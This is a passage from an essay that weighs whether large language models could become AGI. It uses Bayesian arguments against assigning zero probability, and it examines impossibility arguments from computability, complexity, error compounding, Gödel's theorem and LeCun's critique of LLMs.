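Lindley argued that if two people both obey the rule, suitable data will eventually bring them to agree. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and an optimist at 60% (these numbers are also invented). Six independent findings, each ten times likelier if H is true, would put the sceptic at 99.9% and the optimist even higher. Six findings of the same strength in the other direction would put both below one in 600,000. But if one of them starts at zero, no experiment can settle the matter between them. Lindley observed that someone who is certain a colleague's hypothesis is false, when the colleague thinks it possible,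 is denying that a critical experiment could exist. This matters in practice in the dispute between LeCun and Brockman, because outsiders most need a test that could decide it.

Lindley made an exception for logic. Once a calculation has established the millionth digit of π, it is correct to give the other nine possible digits a probability of zero. A proof that LLMs cannot become AGI would also justify a probability of zero, and several people claim to have one. However, a theorem is about a mathematical object, such as a network with certain stated limits. Applying it to a product that OpenAI sells requires the further claim that the product has those limits. That claim is empirical, so Cromwell's rule applies to it even if the theorem is correct.

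Some people would go further than Lindley. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* mentions the view that the rule should extend to logical facts, presumably because people make mistakes in proofs too. Yudkowsky would prefer a theory of probability that excludes 0 and 1. He notes that even a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so nobody can be infinitely certain that it will show a number from 1 to 6. He concedes that without 0 and 1, mathematicians would have to re-derive every theorem that relies on probabilities adding up to 1. The forum commenter blakestacey objects by asking what probability "E or not E" would have. The objection is sound, because ordinary probability theory must assign 1 to statements that cannot be false. But it doesn't help a sceptic about LLMs, because "LLMs will never become AGI" is not such a statement.

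### What a zero costs a forecaster

A *scoring rule* penalizes a forecaster based on the stated probability and what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Pretraining uses the same penalty. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

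| Stated probability | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.810 |

Under the logarithmic rule, saying 0 instead of 1% lowers the penalty by about 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the penalty is infinite instead of 4.6, and no later success can make up for it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% can expect an average penalty of 0.056 by saying so and an infinite one by saying 0. The expected penalty for saying 0 is also infinite for a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a billion, so saying 0 is worthwhile only for a forecaster who is completely certain.

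The Brier rule penalizes a mistaken zero much less. Saying 0 instead of 1% lowers the penalty by 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and raises it by about 0.02 if it does. A forecaster who had to choose between these two answers would score better on average by saying 0 if their real credence was below 0.5%. Lindley reports a result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that if a person's numbers break the laws of probability, some other set of numbers would have scored better under this rule whatever happened. But a zero breaks none of those laws, so the result does not rule it out.

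The argument from penalties therefore depends on the choice of rule. The logarithmic rule suits a gambler who divides all her money among the outcomes in proportion to her credences. If she puts nothing on "yes" and "yes" happens, she has no money left for the next bet. The Brier rule better fits a forecasting contest, where one bad answer among hundreds does limited damage. Someone answering a journalist's question risks embarrassment at most, so the better reason to avoid zero is that it prevents learning from new evidence.

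### Whether a rational person may ever say zero

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether it is always irrational to assign a probability of zero to something possible. The usual standard, *coherence*, requires that no set of bets a person considers fair would together guarantee that person a loss. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny wanted a stronger standard, now called *strict coherence*. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Shimony's definition, under which a person violates the standard by accepting bets on which he "can at best lose nothing" and might lose something.

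A credence of zero commits you to accepting bets that you can't gain from but might lose. Suppose someone asks LeCun to give away tickets on which he must pay a dollar each if an LLM becomes AGI. If his credence is zero, the fair price of a ticket is nothing, so he should have no objection to giving away a million of them. He gains nothing by doing so, and if there is any possibility that he is wrong, he can lose a million dollars. A sceptic who hesitates for that reason probably does not have a credence of zero.

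The principle behind strict coherence, called *regularity*, is that a person's credence in anything they regard as possible should be above zero. The philosopher David Lewis defended it with the argument from learning. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, he wrote that someone who violated it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

Opponents of regularity rely on cases with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. The probability that the first *n* tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, so an endless run of heads must be less probable than 1/2ⁿ for every *n*. Zero is the only non-negative real number that small. Yet an endless run of heads seems possible, since it is no stranger than any other particular sequence. A dart thrown at random at a board raises the same problem, because it will hit some exact point even though each point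 has probability zero.

Lewis replied that such events have *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against this using a fair coin tossed forever. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *y* the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss has a one-half chance of landing heads, so *x* is half of *y*. But both events are endless runs of heads, so *x* and *y* should be equal. Then *x* would equal half of itself, which is possible only if *x* is zero.

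In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2017), Howson rejects the argument. In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019), he returns to its premise that the two events have the same structure and so must have the same probability. Parker replies in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability* that Howson's objection is about the sets that represent the events, and that it fails. Thong continues the debate in *Not staying regular?* (2025), which shows that four claims about rational confidence can't all be true, though each has some appeal. One of them is that credences are ordinary real numbers.

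Hájek (2012), in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, concludes that regularity is untenable as a norm of rationality. In the slides for his talk *Staying Regular?*, he describes the debate as an arms race. Defenders add infinitesimals to the available probabilities, opponents respond with a larger space of possibilities, and a theorem by Alexander Pruss shows that the opponents can always win. Easwaran is more cautious, saying he has no definitive argument against regularity, only answers to the main arguments for it. For example, he answers the argument from free tickets by saying that a person may turn down a bet with an expected value of exactly zero if it offers a chance of loss and none of gain. A sceptic who assigns a probability of zero could therefore refuse to give away the tickets without contradicting himself.

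Hájek, too, takes events of probability zero into account. He compares getting nothing with getting a free bet that pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on the midpoint of a line. Both have an expected value of zero, but he says the free bet is better.

If Hájek and Williamson are right, a zero for something possible is not always a mistake, but this does little to justify a zero about LLMs. Arithmetic forces the zeros in their examples, because infinitely many equally good alternatives have to share a total probability of 1. The question about 2036 has two answers, and nothing forces either to zero. "Yes" also covers many designs, companies and dates, so it resembles a region of a dartboard rather than an exact point, and a dart thrown at random has a positive chance of hitting any region with some area. Lindley's version of the rule for continuous quantities allows a probability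 of zero for a single point but not for a whole region.

The stubbornness is also more harmful with LLMs. Easwaran argues that refusing to believe a dart hit an exact point isn't stubborn if nobody can ever observe that it did. But fifteen judges could observe an LLM outperforming professionals, and partial evidence will arrive for years before they meet. To defend a zero with these examples, a sceptic would have to explain why success by an LLM is like an endless run of heads and not just a very long one. The probability of 100 heads in a row is about one in 10³⁰, which is still positive.

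### Rounding, the burden of proof and fantasies

People who say "zero" may mean only "close to zero". That is normal English, and it would be pedantic to call it a violation of Bayes' theorem. But a near-zero claim needs a number, because 0.4% and 0.0001% both round to 0%, and a listener who hears "zero" can't tell which the speaker means. After evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if H is true than if it is false, someone who started at 0.4% should be at about 80%, while someone who started at 0.0001% should still be at only about 0.1%.

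Asking a sceptic what would change his mind is a good way to find out whether he is rounding a small probability down to zero. If he names an event and admits that it might happen, his probability was above zero. LeCun's "absolutely no way" and "never" sound like more than rounding, but people also use such words for emphasis, and he has not given a number.

Another reply is that the burden of proof lies with those who say that LLMs can become AGI. Carlini takes this seriously, because if he claimed that somebody could build a magic box that does everything a human can do, only better, he would have to show it, and he couldn't answer that nobody had proved it impossible. But he also considers that if someone has shown a trend that holds over six orders of magnitude and predicts that it will continue for three more, the doubter may have to explain why it should stop. He ends up unsure who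 bears the burden.

The burden of proof doesn't matter much to a forecaster, because it determines who has to produce evidence and what to do if they fail, not how probable something is. A jury that acquits for lack of proof may still think the defendant probably did it. Similarly, if the optimists fail to make their case, a company may be right not to stake its future on AGI, but that failure doesn't reduce anyone's credence to zero. Someone who says "the probability is zero" is making a much stronger claim than "you haven't shown it", and should be able to say how they know.

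Carlini compares LLMs with towers and hot-air balloons, which get closer to the moon but will never reach it. Physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't, but he knows of no such law for LLMs. Critics instead draw lines that they expect LLMs never to cross. Carlini did this himself in about 2021, when it seemed obvious to him that next-token prediction could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain that it would not produce an internal world model. He now thinks LLMs have crossed every clear line he might have drawn. He advises sceptics to write down a specific line in advance and to admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. This is a fairer demand than a proof of impossibility, but someone who puts the probability at exactly zero can meet it only by choosing a line that they are certain no model will cross.

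Cromwell's rule doesn't require anyone to take every fantasy seriously, because it allows any probability above zero, however small. Suppose someone claims that a particular pocket calculator will become AGI, and a listener gives the claim a probability of one in a trillion. Even after the listener sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the probability is only about one in a billion, and the listener can still ignore the claim. Most fantasies have to be very improbable anyway because they contradict each other, and at most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1% or more.

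The objection is stronger when the stakes are enormous. Someone could argue that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves attention if the outcome would be important enough, and decision theorists disagree about how to answer this. But setting the probability to zero would be a poor answer, because it changes a belief about the world to avoid an awkward decision. It is more honest to keep the tiny probability and decline to act on it.

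None of this shows that LLMs are likely to become AGI. A probability of one in a billion satisfies Cromwell's rule, and someone may have good reasons to choose a number that low. The rule also forbids a probability of 1 for anything that logic cannot prove, so it rules out Brockman's position too, if "definitively answered" means that he has no doubt left. Narayanan and Kapoor's "virtually no chance" and Hassabis's 50% are both compatible with the rule, and only evidence about LLMs can show which is closer to the truth.

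## Testing the arguments that it is impossible

A proof of impossibility would justify a probability of zero, under Lindley's exception for logic. Computer science has such proofs, and the best known concerns the *halting problem*, which is to write a program that takes any other program and its input and always reports correctly whether that program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write such a program.

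Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then build a program D that contains H. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if it got its own text as input. D then runs forever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "runs forever". When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

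Faster computers and better training don't change the result, because it defines the task exactly and assumes only that H is a program. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) therefore applies it to LLMs. An LLM may explain convincingly why a program will stop without having established that it does.

The halting problem doesn't separate LLMs from people. Nobody has shown that people can solve it for every program either, and an AGI only has to match people. Programmers only need to show that particular programs halt, and nothing in Turing's proof prevents an LLM from doing the same. A proof that LLMs cannot become AGI would have to be as general as Turing's and also show that people can do something LLMs never could.

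### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is *intractable*. This means that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could keep up.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than a program choosing at random. She doesn't have to succeed every time. This standard is far below AGI, so if meeting it is intractable, building AGI this way must be too.

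The proof links her task to a problem that theorists believe has no fast solution. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, she could also solve this problem quickly, by running the method on the strings and checking whether the resulting program beat a coin toss.

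Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a mistake in how van Rooij and colleagues' proof uses the letter D. They describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof requires the learning method to work for any D that a computer can sample from quickly. That includes distributions whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be unpredictable. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a method could exploit its regularities, such as the fact that chess players obey the rules of chess.

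Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that neural networks can already learn. Every step still holds if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet a neural network learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the examples include what they wrote down, and the task may become unfair if the examples leave it out. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but that isn't a defect of machine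 learning, since other people couldn't predict them either.

His objection refutes the proof, but the conclusion could still be true, and he says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives a more careful version of the theorem, which holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers do make such assumptions when they choose an architecture, because every architecture has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Children have one too, and they learn to behave like people from far fewer words than an LLM is trained on. Experiments are needed to find out whether the bias of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, is good enough to learn human behaviour.

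If the proof worked, it would cover existing models, larger ones and modified successors, insofar as they learn by imitating people. It would also cover LeCun's designs if they learned that way. It would not obviously cover reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards the model for solving the task rather than for doing what a person did.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

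A person given five cups in a row and a long list of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on) can work out the final order by updating it after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately after reading the list is at a disadvantage, because its fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the list is.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* why a transformer fits this description. A small circuit can replace each layer, and because the number of layers is constant, the stacked circuits also have constant depth. The majority gates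 do the averaging in the network's attention mechanism.

The cup problem probably lies outside TC⁰. The same is probably true of solving systems of linear equations and of checking whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. This is uncertain because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Even this well-studied limit on transformers therefore depends partly on a conjecture.

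The limit also applies only to a model that answers without first writing intermediate tokens. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a model can compute when it can write such tokens and read them back.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
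| About log *n* | Hardly more |
| About *n* | All that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly those in P |

The written tokens serve as memory. To imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the network writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the network adds up all the moves to find that position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result by a different method, showing that *T* written tokens are enough to compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

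Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses a slightly idealized transformer, with a simplified form of attention and an unusual form of normalization. This matters less now that Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine, if the length of their output is unlimited. However, the theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. A polynomial number of tokens can also be enormous, so Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for that long would often be impractical.

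LeCun made an informal version of the one-pass argument while he was at Meta. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he objects that an LLM uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is, while people think longer about harder questions. He agreed that this was a fundamental flaw, but he also said that the total computation is proportional to the length of the answer, so a model can use more computation on a harder question by writing more. He expected systems that could adjust their computation to the difficulty of the question to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs, but the reasoning models that companies now sell are autoregressive LLMs with further training.

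The one-pass limit therefore constrains existing models, and larger ones built and trained the same way, only when they must answer without written reasoning. A modified design could also avoid the limit. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that run the same layers repeatedly before they produce a token. Such a network can carry out every deterministic computation that written reasoning can, with as many repetitions as the written reasoning has steps.

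### Whether errors must accumulate

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. LeCun has turned this into a short calculation. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 1%, this probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Because he makes an exception for a major redesign, his argument concerns existing models and larger ones of the same kind.

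Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real errors are independent and impossible to correct. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

Even if both assumptions hold, the formula does not imply that long tasks are impossible, because it sets no lower limit on the error rate *e*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

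A sceptic could argue that the error rate will not fall that far. Coveney and Succi (2025) argue this in *The wall confronting large language models* from scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size and its performance. They consider it "intractable by any reasonable measure" to make LLMs reliable enough for scientific work by scaling them up. If they are right, building larger models in the same way faces a serious obstacle. But scaling laws are extrapolations from measurements, so they cannot support a probability of exactly zero.

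The assumption that errors are independent turns out to be false, which at first seems to help the sceptics. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no better in this respect. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for such a process, in which the error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. With invented values of 0.1% for the first step and 1% growth per step,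 the 500th step would fail about 14% of the time. LeCun's calculation would then be too optimistic.

However, Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in models that reason in writing before they answer. These models also completed far longer sequences in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, could do more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These 2025 results come from simple arithmetic, but they show that autoregression does not by itself make errors grow.

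The error rate *e* can also vary for a single model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) traces many mistakes to imprecise attention in tasks with a large number of similar tokens, so the rate depends on the task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a few key tokens, which depend on distant context and decide whether the answer is right, from the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines. It cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens are key tokens.

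Distinguishing key tokens from the rest does not by itself show that long answers can be reliable. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 90 key tokens, and the average error rate is still 1% but all the errors fall on key tokens. Each key token then has an error rate of 11%, and the probability of a correct answer is 0.0025%, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly over all the tokens. Long answers could still be reliable if, as Arbuzov and colleagues also hypothesize, the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

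The assumption that errors cannot be corrected is the weakest. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had an LLM solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For every move, their system called a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks without a mistake.

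If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, the probability that it wins by being *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 99%, which matches the error rate in LeCun's example, requiring a lead of four votes gives about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, to reach the same principle that checking each small part can keep the errors of a very long process near zero.

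Voting works only if repeated attempts fail in different ways. In 10,000 test steps, two runs of the model never made an error on the same step. But in the full puzzle, more steps than expected had two wrong votes at the start, until the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. One step took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, and each step had a single correct answer that was easy to compare, whereas someone writing a business plan has neither. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that errors must accumulate, at least for a system that includes an LLM. It doesn't show how much an LLM can correct when nobody can say exactly what a correct step is.

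LeCun seems to accept part of this. He told Fridman that LLMs can generate many candidate answers and select the best, but that this is "horribly inefficient" compared with his own approach. His objection is to the amount of computation required, and computation can become cheaper.

### Theorems about every possible question

Several mathematicians have proved that LLMs must sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce false statements. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes some of these proofs and adds another. One earlier proof uses Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that an LLM cannot check all its own answers. Another shows that no LLM can learn every function a computer can compute.

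The second result follows from a trick much like Turing's. We number all the models that some training method could produce, and all possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. A computer could work out these correct answers, but every model on the list gets at least one of them wrong.

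The argument is valid, but if we put people on the list instead of models, each of them would get a question wrong too. No definition of AGI in use requires a system that never makes mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, would compare the system with professionals, who misremember things and sometimes make them up. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure, although that is what we want an honest adviser to say when they lack the answer. So the theorem covers all four meanings of "today's LLMs" but does not make AGI less likely under any of them. We need to measure how often models state falsehoods on questions that matter, and whether they can learn to admit ignorance.

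The new proof in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* concerns a single model answering a single question. The paper concludes that the step that combines the model's pieces of knowledge into an answer cannot have every desirable property at once. This limit is more interesting because it identifies a trade-off inside the model. But to use it as an argument against AGI, someone would have to show that human brains combine what they know without any such trade-off.

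*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that a system is general only relative to some distribution of tasks, and that no agent with finite resources can certify from the inside that it is an AGI. Neither point helps a sceptic much. People are not good at every conceivable task either, and the bet on 2036 specifies the tasks by listing occupations and has 15 judges do the certifying.

### Complex systems that nobody can model

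The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest claim, that no machine will ever be an AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument of their book and answers its critics. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that no program can reproduce what people do.

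The formal part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all possible cases at one time. The argument's example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% per round, but a typical gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% per round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.95 per round.

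Machine learning theory guarantees that good results in training will carry over to use if the data in both cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data and the guarantee does not apply. They infer that AGI is impossible.

Non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. For example, if someone draws a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it forever, the process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was drawn. Yet after 1,000 tosses, anyone can predict the share of heads in the next 1,000 quite well. If the rules themselves change, that guarantee is lost, but this means only that a model might fail, and a model can be useful without a guarantee.

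Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that people cope with a changing world too, and they call this ability intelligence. They also hold that the mind is entirely material, so some physical process learned from a finite past to cope with the future. They would reply that nobody can write down a model of that process, since it would require the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. But an AGI wouldn't need such a model, because it only has to match what people can do, by whatever process. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human without modeling any neurons. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that general competence, unlike competence at Go, requires reproducing the whole organism. Their evidence is that intoxication and brain disease impair thinking. This shows that brains depend on all their parts, but it shows little about other designs.

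Landgrebe and Smith's objections to some optimistic arguments are stronger. A theorem from around 1990 proves that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and people sometimes cite it as proof that networks can be intelligent. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem does not show that training would find the right network. They also reject the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain obeys physical laws. Even if such a simulation is possible in principle, the argument does not show how to obtain the model.

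The same point limits their own conclusion. They say they do not consider the dynamics of complex systems uncomputable, only that the models "cannot be obtained". This is a prediction about what researchers and their algorithms will find, so Cromwell's rule applies to it. It covers all four readings and every design LeCun might prefer.

Landgrebe and Smith also offer a test. They expect machines to do poorly on benchmarks with constantly renewed, unpublished tasks, because they think models cannot cope with sequences missing from their training data. Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's plainer harness, which counts against this, though the games had fixed rules.

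### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which derive conclusions from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. Gödel constructed a sentence G that in effect states that the system cannot prove G. A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true.

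The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this sets people apart from machines, because any machine that does mathematics corresponds to a formal system and cannot prove its own G, while a person can see that G is true. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

Hilary Putnam and others replied that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G outright, a person must know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but a system that captured everything a human mathematician can work out would be very complicated, and nobody could simply see that it was consistent. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments require people to have that ability, and neither has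 shown that people do.

It is also doubtful whether an LLM is the kind of system Gödel's theorems cover. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a related limit to LLMs with fixed parameters, provided the model is coherent and sufficiently expressive. Chatbots contradict themselves often enough to put their coherence in doubt. People also contradict themselves, which is another reason to be cautious about treating a mathematician as a consistent formal system.

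If Lucas and Penrose were right, no digital computer of any design could match a mathematician in every respect, so LeCun's project would fail along with OpenAI's. A system could still pass the test for 2036, because no occupation consists of recognizing the Gödel sentences of one's own mind.

### What the proofs leave to evidence

To use invented numbers, a sceptic might be 95% sure that the premise of an impossibility argument is true, and think LLMs would have a 20% chance of becoming AGI if it were false. That sceptic should still give LLMs a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of becoming AGI.

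Some firm-sounding papers offer a judgement about evidence, not a proof. For example, *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) calls deep neural networks "poor candidates" for AGI because of their many limitations. The table separates what the arguments in this section establish from what a sceptic has to add.

| Argument | Proved | Assumed when applied to AGI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | No program can tell for every program whether it stops | AGI would have to do this, though people apparently can't | Whether LLMs can match people |
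| Learning human behaviour is intractable | No fast method can learn every distribution, if a standard conjecture holds | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest cases | Whether transformers have a suitable inductive bias |
| Limits of one pass | Without writing, a transformer solves only problems in TC⁰ | TC⁰ is smaller than P, and the model may not write before answering | Whether training finds the long computations that are possible |
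| Compounding error | (1 − *e*)ⁿ approaches zero if *e* stays fixed | Errors are independent, and nothing corrects them | How low *e* can go, and how well LLMs can check open-ended work |
| Unavoidable hallucination | Every model gets some question wrong | AGI must be infallible | How often models err on questions that matter |
| Complex systems | A guarantee for machine learning lapses when the distribution changes | Without the guarantee, no machine can cope | How well models handle new situations |
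| Gödel's theorem | A consistent formal system with basic arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth | People escape this limit, and LLMs are such systems | Whether brains do anything that computers can't |

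## Weighing the abilities that language models are said to lack

Even without a proof, a sceptic can argue from what LLMs fail to do. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, when GPT-4 was the leading model, LeCun named four abilities he considers essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, remembering things over the long term, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs either lacked these abilities or had them only in a very primitive form. Other critics add learning from a few examples, solving unfamiliar problems and the judgement needed for original research.

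How much such a gap matters depends on what it would take to close it. More scaling might be enough. Developers might have to modify the recipe, for example by letting the parameters change after release. Or the ability might be beyond anything built on an LLM. Only a gap of this last kind can support the claim that the probability is near zero for LLMs in general. If the ability requires a modified recipe, the sceptic may be right that larger versions of today's models won't become AGI, but someone may find the modification, and a descendant of those models could then become AGI.

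### Understanding the physical world

LeCun's case begins with a comparison of data. The models of that time had learned from about 10¹³ tokens of text, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. The child has therefore received

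16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

about 50 times as much as the model. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it.

Fridman suggested that text might be worth more per byte, because its writers have already compressed what they know. LeCun agreed that text is compressed but thought this made it worse to learn from. He said a network that learns by prediction needs redundant data, where one part helps predict another, and video is much more redundant than text.

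We can't learn how many bytes of data a child needs by counting how many it receives. People born blind miss nearly all the visual data, yet many become lawyers, programmers or mathematicians. They still touch things and move around, so LeCun could be right that intelligence needs some contact with the world. Leading models now take in images and sound too, though LeCun called the early versions "hacks" because they weren't trained on video and didn't understand intuitive physics.

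An obvious remedy would be to predict video the way an LLM predicts text, but LeCun says that he and his colleagues at Meta worked on this for about ten years and essentially failed. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows a useful way to assign probabilities to every possible video frame. When a camera pans across a room, a network may be able to predict that there will be a wall, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet, and training still penalizes it for every wrong pixel.

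LeCun's alternative, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead of its pixels. Training works as follows:

1. Software takes an image or video *x* and makes a damaged copy *x*′, for instance by blanking out a large block.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns each version into a list of numbers, its *representation*. These are E(*x*) and E(*x*′).
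3. A second network, the predictor P, uses E(*x*′) to guess E(*x*).
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the guess P(E(*x*′)) and E(*x*).

An encoder could bring the distance to zero without learning anything by producing the same numbers for every picture. Older methods prevent this by also pushing the representations of different pictures apart. Some newer ones train only the branch that handles the damaged copy and let the other branch follow it. If training succeeds, the encoder keeps what it can predict, such as the course of a road, and drops what it can't, such as the fluttering of leaves beside it.

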